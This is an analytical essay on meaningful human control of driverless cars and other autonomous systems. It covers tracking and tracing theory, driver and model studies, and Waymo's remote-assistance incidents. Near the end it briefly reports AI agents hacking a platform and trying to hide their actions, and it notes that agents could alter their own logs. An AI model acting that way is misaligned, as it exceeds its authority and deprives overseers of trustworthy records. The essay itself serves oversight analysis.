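The 2018 definition of tracking requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio address this by ranking reasons by how closely they influence the vehicle's behaviour. They build on the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control, and add laws and social norms, which influence behaviour less closely.

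| Distance from the vehicle's behaviour | Who typically has the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest | Lawmakers and society | People must stop to help after a crash |
| Far | The company and its designers | The car should leave extra space in rain |
| Middle | The rider or driver | Get home safely |
| Near | A driver, or a remote agent giving advice | Pass the parked van on the left |
| Nearest | Whoever is steering | Brake now |

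The scale is continuous, and the rows divide it only for convenience. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss drivers more than remote agents, but advice about a parked van would belong near the bottom. Companies express their reasons through settings. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that makes a vehicle extra cautious by limiting it to a low top speed and keeping it further from other vehicles.

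Other road users may never instruct the car, but their reasons can affect its behavior through traffic law or its design. In another story from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a man named John comes upon the same wreck as Lucy while his car is driving itself. He does not want to stop and tries to accelerate away. The car disables his controls, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to offer help. Its behavior reflects the victims' interests and the legal duty to rescue them, rather than his plan to go home.

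Both fictional cars follow two rules:

- Respond to a nearer reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
- Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

These rules put safety and law ahead of the driver's freedom. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer them as one possible policy and accept that reasonable people may prefer another. Always favouring the more distant reason could also go wrong, for example if a general traffic rule prevented a car from making way for an ambulance.

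A reason's distance on the scale does not depend on network delay. When someone on Earth steers a rover on Mars, their reason is very close to the rover's behaviour, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes later.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking applies to the whole system, including people, roads and rules. This is their reply to the objection that no car understands reasons well enough to rank them. For example, a speed limit reflects lawmakers' reasons, and a car can obey it without understanding why it exists. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. If the Tesla had been better at avoiding lorries, it would have done more of what its driver wanted.

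### Four properties for developers

An engineer cannot build directly from tracking and tracing, because neither condition specifies what to put in a design. A group of engineers, philosophers and designers therefore derived four properties that a team can work on. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply them to the people and the software together:

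- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the software stays within it. Besides the conditions a car can handle, this domain covers where the car ought to operate. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
- People and software have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation. A driver who thinks the car has seen a motorcyclist, when it has not, lacks this.
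- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. If a driver has half a second to prevent a crash, the company should not give that driver full responsibility for it.
- Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The links should work in both directions, so that people know their responsibility beforehand and investigators can trace it afterwards.

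The four properties are easier to check than the original conditions, but they still require judgement. A company can list the streets where its cars operate, but whether the cars should drive past a school when pupils are leaving is partly a moral question.

### The view that a person must be able to intervene

Liu and Xu (2025) offer a rival view in *Human-controllable AI*. They agree that someone must be accountable, but they also want people to take part at critical stages of a system's operation. People must understand how the system reaches its decisions and have an effective way to correct it. The chapter also cites a definition by Boardman and Butcher that requires people to be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act follows similar reasoning.

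Liu and Xu would give humans more authority as the risk rises. Software can handle routine tasks such as data entry alone. In tasks such as content moderation, it can propose decisions under human supervision. In surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it should only support a human, who makes the final decision. If a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic program, the program must accept the correction. On this view, software would undermine human control if it overruled the person, as an ADS may do in fleet response.

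The two accounts differ on whether a driverless car is under human control when it brakes for a child within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve or stop the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still count it as controlled, because the car did what its designers, lawmakers and the child's parents all had reason to want, provided that somebody also meets the tracing condition. Liu and Xu want people to keep the ability to reject or change what the software does in areas that involve life safety, including autonomous driving. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out a car that has to act faster than any human.

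Supporters of intervention could sensibly reply that people authorised emergency braking in advance. But they would then be accepting that people can exercise control before the event, which is the main claim of the 2018 account.

Their stronger argument concerns unforeseen situations. Designers cannot build in a response to a reason they never considered, but a person at the scene may recognise it at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to concede that tracking fails in such a case unless the system can bring in a person or stay out of the situation. They also reject Roorda's confidence in advance planning. A commander would have to know how accurate a weapon is, what weaknesses its software has, whether civilians are present and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time, and existing procedures do not guarantee this knowledge.

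The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about routine, fast decisions, where requiring a person to intervene could make a car less safe without giving anyone real control.

### Whether tracking is too easy to claim

Almost any behaviour responds to somebody's reasons. A car that speeds past a school may track its rider's wish to get home and its company's wish to complete more trips. If the company can choose which reasons are "relevant", it can claim that nearly anything the car does is under human control.

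The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action regardless of what people want. He adds that tracking can help decide who is responsible only if reasons are relative to particular people. This conflicts with moral theories in which everyone has the same reasons, including many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results.

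Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipated the problem. They write that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement, and they separate control from good behaviour. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and she is clearly to blame.

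That answer works for assigning blame, but it makes the concept much less reassuring to the public. A company that claims its cars are under meaningful human control should have to name the reasons the cars track, and show through tests that the cars' behaviour changes when those reasons change.

### Blame without power

A system can also appear to satisfy tracing by assigning responsibility to someone who could not have prevented the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

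In its defence after the 2016 crash, Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. But the driver may not have had the training to supervise such a car, and the name "autopilot" may have led him to expect too much of it.

Defenders of the 2018 account can reply that this is a failure of tracing, which requires real understanding as well as formal responsibility. But a well-trained supervisor may understand exactly what a car cannot do and still have no time to stop it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues handle this problem better by making responsibility depend on ability and authority.

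### Vague meanings and weak oversight

Critics also complain that the phrase has too many meanings. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people use it for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. The phrase is also ambiguous for cars, since someone may control a vehicle's destination but not its next turn. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition, but they value it as common ground for supporters and critics of autonomous technology. That may help diplomats start a negotiation, but an engineer needs to know who must control what, and by when.

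Another objection is that human oversight often fails even when everyone agrees on what it means. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. The policies may then make faulty systems look acceptable. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight will work.

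This weakens the intervention view most, because that view depends on a person noticing an error and correcting it in time. It also affects tracing, because engineers and managers can misunderstand a system too. Training may help, but the best response is to demand evidence, as Green does.

### A simulator study of 24 drivers

Researchers have begun to look for that evidence in driving. Earlier studies mostly assessed meaningful human control from crash reports or interviews. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what drivers did and asked them how much control they felt they had.

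The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. They repeatedly drove 1.4 km along a simulated rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached. They could steer but not brake. Each person did one drive by hand and eight with automation, four in each of two modes:

- In haptic shared control, the person and the software steered together and could feel each other's forces on the wheel.
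- In traded control, the software steered until the person turned the wheel hard enough to take over completely. It took control back gradually after the person eased off.

In every automated drive, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the car understood their intentions.

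Shared control kept drivers more involved than traded control did. They reacted to the failure faster, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. In exploratory comparisons, they also reported a greater sense of control.

However, drivers' feelings were a poor guide to their behaviour. The researchers had predicted 15 links between the ratings and measurements such as reaction time, but the data confirmed only one, which was that drivers felt less understood when they and the software pushed harder against each other. Contrary to another prediction, drivers felt more in control when their reactions were slower.

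The software followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it could not understand anybody's intentions. A car can therefore make people feel understood without responding to their reasons. Participants also felt highly responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them to intervene. A company could make operators who have little power feel the same way, which is Elish's worry.

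The sample was small and came from a university community, and the researchers present the study mainly as a test of their method. They considered only the driver's reasons and did not examine whether the car was operating where it should.

### Testing whether software responds to reasons

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested tracking directly in vision-language models, AI models that take in images and text and can recommend a driving decision with an explanation. The explanation may sound reasonable without having influenced the decision, so the researchers changed the reasons and the situation to see whether the decision changed too.

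In their scenario, a car has been following a cyclist on a narrow road where a double solid line prohibits overtaking. In an earlier study, a clear majority of the experts had recommended overtaking anyway when the other lane was empty. The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running each set-up 30 times. When they weren't given a list of human reasons, all three versions always stayed behind the cyclist.

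The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, with physical safety always first. The largest model now overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also instructed to reason step by step or compare the options. The smallest model never overtook with the reasons alone, and overtook in at most 11 runs with the extra instructions.

Next, they took the largest model, added an oncoming vehicle and tried 120 combinations of conditions, again with 30 runs each. They summarised the results in a formula for the probability p of overtaking:

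ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

T is the time before the car would meet the oncoming vehicle, rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. B is 1 if another vehicle is waiting behind, and U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry. F is the time already spent behind the cyclist, rescaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. L is 1 if the prompt limits the explanation to a few sentences.

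With every variable at 0, p is 12.4%. Raising T to 1 makes the right-hand side 1.062, so p rises to 74.3%. From the same 12.4%, a vehicle behind raises p to 34.9%, and a hurried passenger lowers it to 5.6%. The time spent behind the cyclist has no significant effect.

The model responds to oncoming traffic as tracking requires, since a larger gap is a good reason to think overtaking is safe. Its response to L, the requested explanation length, is a serious failure. With the largest gap, asking for a short explanation cuts the probability of overtaking from 74.3% to about 4%. The length of an explanation has nothing to do with whether it is safe to pass a cyclist, so the model resembles the classifier that relied on snow.

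The effect of a hurried passenger is harder to judge. The researchers had expected urgency to encourage overtaking, as it does with human drivers, but lawmakers and cyclists might prefer a car that ignores it. People still have to decide how the model should respond to a reason, because the experiment can measure only how it does respond.

The researchers also chose the model and its instructions partly because they agreed with the experts, which makes the agreement less impressive. They do not claim to have shown that the model uses the reasons internally. They tested only one scenario, with models that were already behind the newest, though their method would work on newer ones. A fuller test would also vary more irrelevant details, such as the wording of the prompt or the colour of the cyclist's jacket, and count how often these changes affect the decision.

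## Judging whether fleet response is human control

Whether people control a driverless car depends on which decision is being judged. On 12 January 2026, one word from a remote agent sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. Eleven days later, another Waymo braked for a child in Santa Monica, California, and hit her at low speed before any agent could have stepped in. Both cars ran the same generation of driving software and could request the same kind of remote help, but people had far more influence over what happened in Austin.

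### The seven questions

An assessor can find out who had that power by putting seven questions to each case.

1. Can a person intervene without being asked? An agent who sees a car only after it sends a request can correct only the doubts that the software registers.
2. Can the machine refuse? The grounds for refusal matter too, since a car that refuses only blocked paths has a narrow power.
3. Would a different answer have changed the outcome? If the car would have done the same thing anyway, the agent decided nothing.
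4. Could the machine check the answer? A power to refuse protects only against errors that the software can detect.
5. Did the person have enough information and time? This includes knowing what the car would do with the answer.
6. Can someone stop the vehicle or the fleet? That person needs a way to learn that it is time to act, as well as the power to do so.
7. Who understood the risk and answers for it? The person nearest the event may not be the one who knew about the danger beforehand.

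How much each answer matters depends on the situation, so the answers can't be added up into a score. Nobody needs to be able to interrupt a car that is edging round a parked van, but that ability matters a great deal when the car is beside a school bus.

### Six cases compared

The Santa Monica collision has two rows in the table because the car braked by itself but later moved to the kerb on an agent's directions.

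| Case | Can a person act unasked? | Can the machine refuse? | Would another answer change the outcome? | Can the machine check the answer? | Enough information and time? | Can someone stop it? | Who understood the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone question | No | Yes | Often | In part | Usually | Yes | The trigger's designers |
| School bus answer | No | Yes, in principle | Yes | Barely | Time, yes; information, unclear | Yes | Company managers, after earlier violations |
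| Path across a driveway | No | Yes | Probably | Space, but not permission | Usually | Yes | Whoever allowed such paths |
| Low-speed nudge | No | Depends on the tool | Yes | Obstacles only | Depends on the camera view | Yes | Company and operator |
| Order to pull over | Yes | Unclear | Yes | The parking place, but not the reason | Yes | Yes | Company managers |
| Santa Monica: braking | No | No hint to refuse | No hint involved | No hint to check | No | Not in time | Under investigation |
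| Santa Monica: move to kerb | After a collision alert | Probably | Unclear | In part | Probably | Yes | Agent and company |

Asking an agent which lane the cones close divides control sensibly. The agent judges which lane the road crew meant to close, and the software decides whether and how to enter the other one. Often the car works out the answer before the agent replies, so the agent decides nothing. This arrangement is weak when the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, as Waymo's cars apparently did on freeways, because the car doesn't ask for help and no agent sees the scene.

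In the school bus case, the car had already stopped, so the agent had no obvious reason to hurry. The agent's "No" let the car move again. The company could also have kept the whole fleet away, as Austin's school district had asked, and having that power makes it more responsible for what followed.

When an agent proposes a path across a private driveway to make way for a truck, the car evaluates ground it would normally avoid. Its sensors can measure the gap but can't detect whether the owner would object. Little harm is likely at low speed, and human drivers do the same thing, so a loose form of control is probably enough. The company's general decision to let agents propose such paths matters more than any single proposal.

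With a low-speed nudge, the operator starts a particular movement and can usually stop it. At 2 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres during a one-second human reaction and two network delays of 150 milliseconds each, the median for Waymo's US centres. The operator therefore has good control on an empty shoulder but not in a gap half a metre wide.

The order to pull over during the San Francisco blackout is the clearest case of human control. It came from managers acting on their own initiative, not from a remote agent answering a car's question, and it affected every car in service. The managers had hours of information, although they gave the order almost an hour after requests for help surged. Each car still had to find somewhere safe to park, but it could not judge whether the order was justified.

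### The Santa Monica collision

The fullest account of the collision is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and hurried across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

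The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. It stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

The police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). But a driver had plenty of reasons to expect a child in the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, the crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked too, but the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, places the SUV in the queue.

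In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so on those figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that a human driver would have. If the estimate is right, giving a person control of the brakes would have made her injuries worse.

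Waymo's comparison leaves out the choice of speed before she appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and a rough calculation suggests that a slightly lower speed would have been enough. Hard braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Here that amount was at least

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

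At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended 40 feet before that point. The calculation assumes the car would have started braking at the same point, and it relies on Waymo's approximate speeds.

The human decision that mattered most was therefore probably how fast Waymo's cars should pass a line of vehicles outside a school in the morning. Engineers and managers could have made that decision months earlier, but an agent could not have made it in time, because a car at 17 mph travels nearly 10 metres during a one-second reaction and the two network delays. Waymo told Senator Markey in its letter that requests for remote assistance "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance".

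After the impact, the agent did have time to make a difference. Moving a car that has just hit someone is dangerous if anyone is still close to it. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) describes an earlier case in San Francisco, where a Waymo pulled away and killed a cat that had been under it for several seconds, while a woman crouched beside the car to coax the cat out. In Santa Monica, the girl had walked to the kerb and the agent waited before directing the car to move.

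It is unclear whether the car needed those directions. Waymo told the senator that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision with or without human confirmation. This car stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb only later. It may have been waiting for the agent or about to move anyway.

Waymo's blog post says that the company called 911 and the car moved to the side of the road, but it doesn't mention the agent's directions. Waymo's crash report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes the impact and the injury but nothing the agent did afterwards. On 3 March, 39 days after the collision, the NTSB described the agent's role. NHTSA separately asked Waymo when the car had requested remote help, where that help came from and how long any delay was, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

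### A machine that accepts 999 hints in 1,000

We can't tell whether a car or its human agents are in control from how often the car accepts their hints alone. Suppose a car may refuse any hint but accepts 999 in every 1,000. A sceptic might say that the right to refuse is a formality and the agents are in control. The manufacturer might reply that the car is in control because it could have refused every hint.

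A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has control if she would brake when a pupil made a mistake, however rarely she uses the pedal. If she watches the road and her pupils drive well, she might brake at only one junction in 1,000 and still have some control at every junction. She would have none if she slept through the lessons and pressed the pedal at the same rate by accident.

For the car, the answer depends on how often the agents are wrong. If they are wrong once in 1,000 hints, a car that refuses one hint in 1,000 might be catching every mistake. If they are wrong 20 times in 1,000, it can catch at most one of the 20:

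largest possible share of wrong hints refused = refusal rate ÷ error rate = 0.1% ÷ 2% = 5%

That car acts on at least 95% of the wrong hints it receives. The share may be higher, because the one hint it refused might have been correct.

An assessor could learn more by changing the content of the 999 accepted hints and replaying them in simulation. A good ADS would refuse nearly all of them if they now sent the car through a parked van, but it might accept them all if they instead changed "yes" to "no" about a bus's lights. The ADS would then control whether the car hits the van, while the agent's answer would determine whether it waits for the bus. Being able to refuse hints therefore gives the ADS control only for the kinds of hint it can judge.

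A high acceptance rate for hints does not prove that the agents control the car. If 900 of 999 accepted hints approved something the car was about to do anyway, the agents changed its behaviour at most 99 times.

A car that can manage without help loses little by rejecting a suggestion, but one with no plan of its own stays stuck. If it keeps refusing, roadside staff eventually come and move it, so a person still makes the decision. None of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often their cars accept suggestions. That rate would be much more useful if the companies broke it down by type of suggestion and by whether the car had an alternative.

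### The case for the machine

Companies come close to arguing that the machine is in control because the agent only advises. The argument's other premises are that the machine may refuse the advice and that whoever may refuse advice is in control.

The claim that agents only advise is true of the cone question, the school bus answer and the driveway path, but it is doubtful for a nudge and false for an order to pull over. The claim that the machine may refuse matches how most of the companies describe their designs.

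The weak claim is that a right to refuse amounts to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that final authority is not enough without the ability to exercise it. Their example is a driver who may overrule a car but has lost track of what is happening on the road. They apply the same principle to software, which they say should have authority only over tasks it can perform. In Austin, the ADS had final authority over a question it had asked because it could not settle the answer itself.

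A defender could reply that the ADS controls the car's movement throughout, and that most of the danger comes from that movement. The car can still brake after a wrong answer about a bus. The Santa Monica car's braking supports this reply, which is right about many collisions. But that car hit the girl even though it braked hard, which shows why a car should not rely on its brakes near children.

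Even a successful defence would show only that the machine is in control, which is not the same as human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only people can have, so a company using this defence still has to say which people control the machine.

### The case for the agent

The opposite view is that the agent is in control because the agent's answers determine outcomes. This assumes that some outcomes depend on the answer, that the agent could have answered differently, and that whoever determines an outcome controls it.

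The Austin incident satisfies the first two assumptions, at least if the agent had a clear enough view, but the third is a problem. Suppose a driver asks a passer-by whether a bridge is open, and the passer-by wrongly says yes. The driver's route depends on the answer, but the passer-by does not control the car. A remote agent likewise doesn't choose when the car sends a request, how the question is worded or how the car uses the reply. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to the pool and may never find out what happened.

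Unlike passers-by, agents work for companies that pay and train them to answer and give them cameras to help. Zoox's agents can also see the car's planned path. An agent who sees that the path goes past the bus and answers "no" has come close to deciding that the car should pass it.

This is a good reply, and it means an agent's share of control depends partly on the design of the screen. An agent who can see the consequences of an answer has more control than one who gets a bare yes/no question, and can fairly bear more responsibility. But the agent's control covers only that one answer. It does not extend to the freeway closures or the braking in Santa Monica, where the public accounts don't describe an agent answering before the car acted.

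### The case for the company

In the third view, the company has control because it sets the triggers, the limits on what agents may do, and the fleet-wide commands. This is meaningful human control only if the company's choices shape what happens on the road, and people at the company understand those choices and answer for them.

The company almost certainly sets the rules its cars and agents follow, and its choices shaped all six cases. Waymo decided that one agent's answer could release a car waiting for a school bus. It also decided how its cars should drive near schools and when to order the fleet off San Francisco's streets.

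The most serious objection is that a company cannot be in control of cars that keep doing what it does not want, just as we would not normally say that someone controls a dog that ignores every command. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software fix, and Reuters reported the same pattern with school buses.

Waymo has firmer control over where its cars go than over how they behave there, so it can make up for weak control of their behavior by limiting where they drive. It restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and by the time it sent the cars back onto freeways in June, it knew what could go wrong.

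There is least public evidence about who understood the risks. Tracing requires at least one person, not just a company, who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. A vice president signed Waymo's letter to the senator, and a senior safety director signed its reply to NHTSA. They spoke for the company, but their signatures don't show who decided that a single "No" was enough to pass a school bus.

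Of the three views, this one fits the cases best. It explains the events in which no agent took part, and it identifies the people who could have done the most to change the outcome. Under this view, a careless agent is still at fault, and fleet response counts as human control only if the company can name the people who made its decisions.

### Tracking and tracing for the agent

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should follow the temperature and not the humidity. In Austin, tracking failed because the car followed the agent's answer exactly but did not respond to the agent's reasons. The agent presumably wanted the car to obey the law and protect the children, but a bare "No" could not convey that.

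The agent only partly satisfies tracing. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request, so this one should have known how to tell whether a bus was signalling. It is less clear whether the agent knew that a single answer would let the car proceed. It is fair to hold the agent responsible for checking the video carelessly, but not for a design that relied on a single check.

School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) two days after the preliminary report, although the NTSB had not yet determined a cause. Coverage like this can turn an agent into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system that other people designed.

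### Tracking and tracing for the company

Waymo's cars sometimes track the company's reasons too selectively. According to NHTSA's record of the December 2025 recall, Waymo had designed the ADS not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. That sensible aim led some cars to drive on before a bus had finished loading. They responded to one of the company's reasons at the expense of the law and the children's safety, which mattered more.

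In the blackout, tracking worked better once managers acted, because the cars responded to their order. The Santa Monica case is harder to judge. If people at Waymo wanted extra caution near schools at drop-off time, driving at 17 mph suggests the car did not respond enough to that wish. If they thought 17 mph was cautious enough, the car tracked the company's reasons but perhaps not those of the parents in the queue. The answers to NHTSA's questions about how the ADS should behave in and around school zones could show which is true.

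The tracing condition becomes easier to satisfy with each incident. By 12 January, Waymo had issued a recall over school buses and the Austin school district had asked it to keep its cars away, so people at Waymo were clearly in a position to understand the risk. They had less warning of the freeway problem, but after the incidents of April and May 2026 they were in a position to understand that risk too.

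### Tracking and tracing for the regulator

Waymo responds quickly to regulators' decisions about where its cars may drive, but much more slowly to their concerns about how the cars drive. When California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, the company suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day. According to CBS News, the DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. NHTSA opened its first school-bus evaluation on 17 October 2025, as the NTSB notes, and opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked nearly 13 months later.

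Regulators also have to understand a risk before they can answer for allowing it. An agency cannot know how much a fleet's safety depends on people unless it knows how often the agents make mistakes and how often they intervene, which the companies would not tell Markey. NHTSA has asked Waymo about remote assistance in the school bus and Santa Monica investigations, so it may know more than the public does.

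### Which failures a better design could repair

Most of what went wrong in Austin can be fixed. A clearer question, a display of what the car will do next and a rule to keep waiting beside a possible school bus would bring the car's behaviour closer to what the agent intends. They would also make the agent's responsibility match what the agent can see and do.

At company level, engineers could make the cars pass standing traffic more slowly near schools at drop-off time. They could also have the fleet start pulling over automatically when waiting times exceed a set limit, rather than leave that decision to managers who hope the power will soon return. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose recording the human decisions behind a system's actions. For the school bus rule, the record would include who approved releasing a car on the basis of one answer and what evidence they had. This would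 fix much of the weakness in tracing.

A better screen or prompt would not fix other failures. No agent can prevent a collision that develops in about a second, so people have to exercise that control beforehand, by setting the car's speed and caution. With better triggers, the software would miss fewer dangers, but it would still miss some. Regulators will still lack error rates unless companies disclose them or the law requires it. Somebody also needs the authority to decide what happens when a school district wants the cars kept away while children board their buses and the company wants to keep driving.

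## Using the design in other machines and in software agents

Fleet response depends on four features of driving that other jobs may lack:

- The car usually has a tolerable way to wait. It can slow down, stop or pull over, although a stopped car may still block an ambulance.
- It can check much of the advice. Its sensors can show that a suggested path is clear, even if they can't show what a road crew meant.
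- Many of its decisions can wait a few seconds. The software makes the faster ones itself, such as when to brake for a child.
- Mistakes show up in logs. Engineers can compare the question, the video and the answer with what the car did next.

A machine that lacks one of these can still ask people for help, but its designer has to find another protection. The table compares Starship Technologies' pavement delivery robots, Plus One Robotics' parcel-picking arms, Zipline's fixed-wing delivery drones, and OpenAI's ChatGPT when it acts for a user.

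| System | Who has the last word | What it can do without an answer | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship robot | A remote person, who can take control | Stay where it is | A tolerable place to wait |
| Plus One arm | The person on what to pick, the robot on how to move | Leave the parcel for a worker | Time |
| Zipline drone | Ground staff on whether the flight continues | Turn back or descend by parachute | A tolerable way to wait |
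| ChatGPT | The user, within OpenAI's rules | Leave the task unfinished | Checking the answer |

### Delivery robots

Starship's six-wheeled robots carry food and groceries along pavements. They mostly drive themselves, but a person can take over remotely. This is less risky than driving a car remotely, because a robot moving at 4 mph travels only about 90 centimetres during a half-second network round trip.

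Even such a slow machine can obstruct people when it stops, because a pavement has little spare room. In October 2019 a Starship robot in Pittsburgh was standing on the dropped kerb that Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, needed to get off the road. The lights changed while she was still in the street. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robots' trial.

The robot's log might have shown only a normal wait to cross. To catch errors like this, a company needs to let passers-by report them. It could also mark dropped kerbs and doorways as no-waiting areas on the robot's map.

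### Parcel-picking robots

When a Plus One robot arm cannot distinguish one parcel from the next, it sends an image to a remote worker, who indicates what to pick. The arm then plans its own movement. This is probably the easiest of the four jobs for the design, because the parcel can wait and the arm detects whether its grip has held, which lets the company test many of the answers within seconds.

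The main drawback of asking for help is lost output. Suppose an arm makes 1,000 picks an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and each request adds 10 seconds. If it asks for help with 1 pick in 100, 100 picks take 370 seconds instead of 360, and it loses less than 3% of its output. If it asks for help with 1 in 10, they take 460 seconds and it loses 22%. A wrong answer usually means a dropped or misrouted parcel, so the company can choose the trigger mostly on cost.

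### Drones

Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016 with small fixed-wing drones that fly planned routes by themselves. Staff on the ground can order a drone to turn back or come down under its parachute.

These drones can't stop in mid-air. They can circle, but at about 100 km/h, five minutes of circling uses more than 8 km of range. The longest safe wait is therefore

waiting time = (range left − distance to base) ÷ speed

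A drone flying at 100 km/h, with 60 km of range left and 45 km from its base, can wait (60 − 45) ÷ 100 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes, before it has to turn back. In practice the wait would be shorter, because the drone would need a reserve for wind. A parachute landing is the closest equivalent to pulling over, but the drone has limited control over what it lands on.

A car can often stop before it asks for help, but a fixed-wing drone has to ask while it can still get home. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do if no one answers in time.

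### Software agents that ask their user

ChatGPT can book travel, pay bills and order food for a user. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, describes when such an agent should stop and ask. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and announced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

In one example described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the agent must propose exact limits before booking a business trip to London, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. This resembles approving a vehicle's plan, except that the user approves a set of limits instead of a single manoeuvre.

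In another example, a user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the agent must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

Waiting is usually harmless in these cases, though a cheap fare may sell out. Checking the answer is much harder. When an agent asks whether to spend $150, the answer is the user's own preference, which no sensor could show to be wrong.

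The lack of an independent check is more dangerous when the answer is about a fact. Suppose an agent may pay a supplier's regular bills of up to $5,000 without asking. Under the Spec, it must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. But a user who has been fooled by a forged email about a new account will confirm the fraudster's details. Asking the user again won't help, just as a second remote agent may repeat the first one's mistake after watching the same video. The software agent needs a separate source, such as a phone number it already had for the supplier.

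Unlike Waymo's agents, the user also has no training or certificate for answering the question. The user may approve requests just to make them stop, much as two volunteers did in Fong, Thorpe and Baur's robot study.

Logs are less reliable too, because a software agent may be able to reach the computer that stores them. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. A company therefore has to keep the logs somewhere the agent cannot change them.

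### Why the machine's last word is disputed

An ADS refuses advice mainly when following it would cause a collision, and almost everybody agrees that cars should avoid collisions. A general agent, though, may disagree with its user about what is worth doing. If it can reject any answer it thinks unwise, it may end up pursuing its own idea of what is good for the user.

The Model Spec, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. It also warns that a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in cases its users did not anticipate. OpenAI says the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide.

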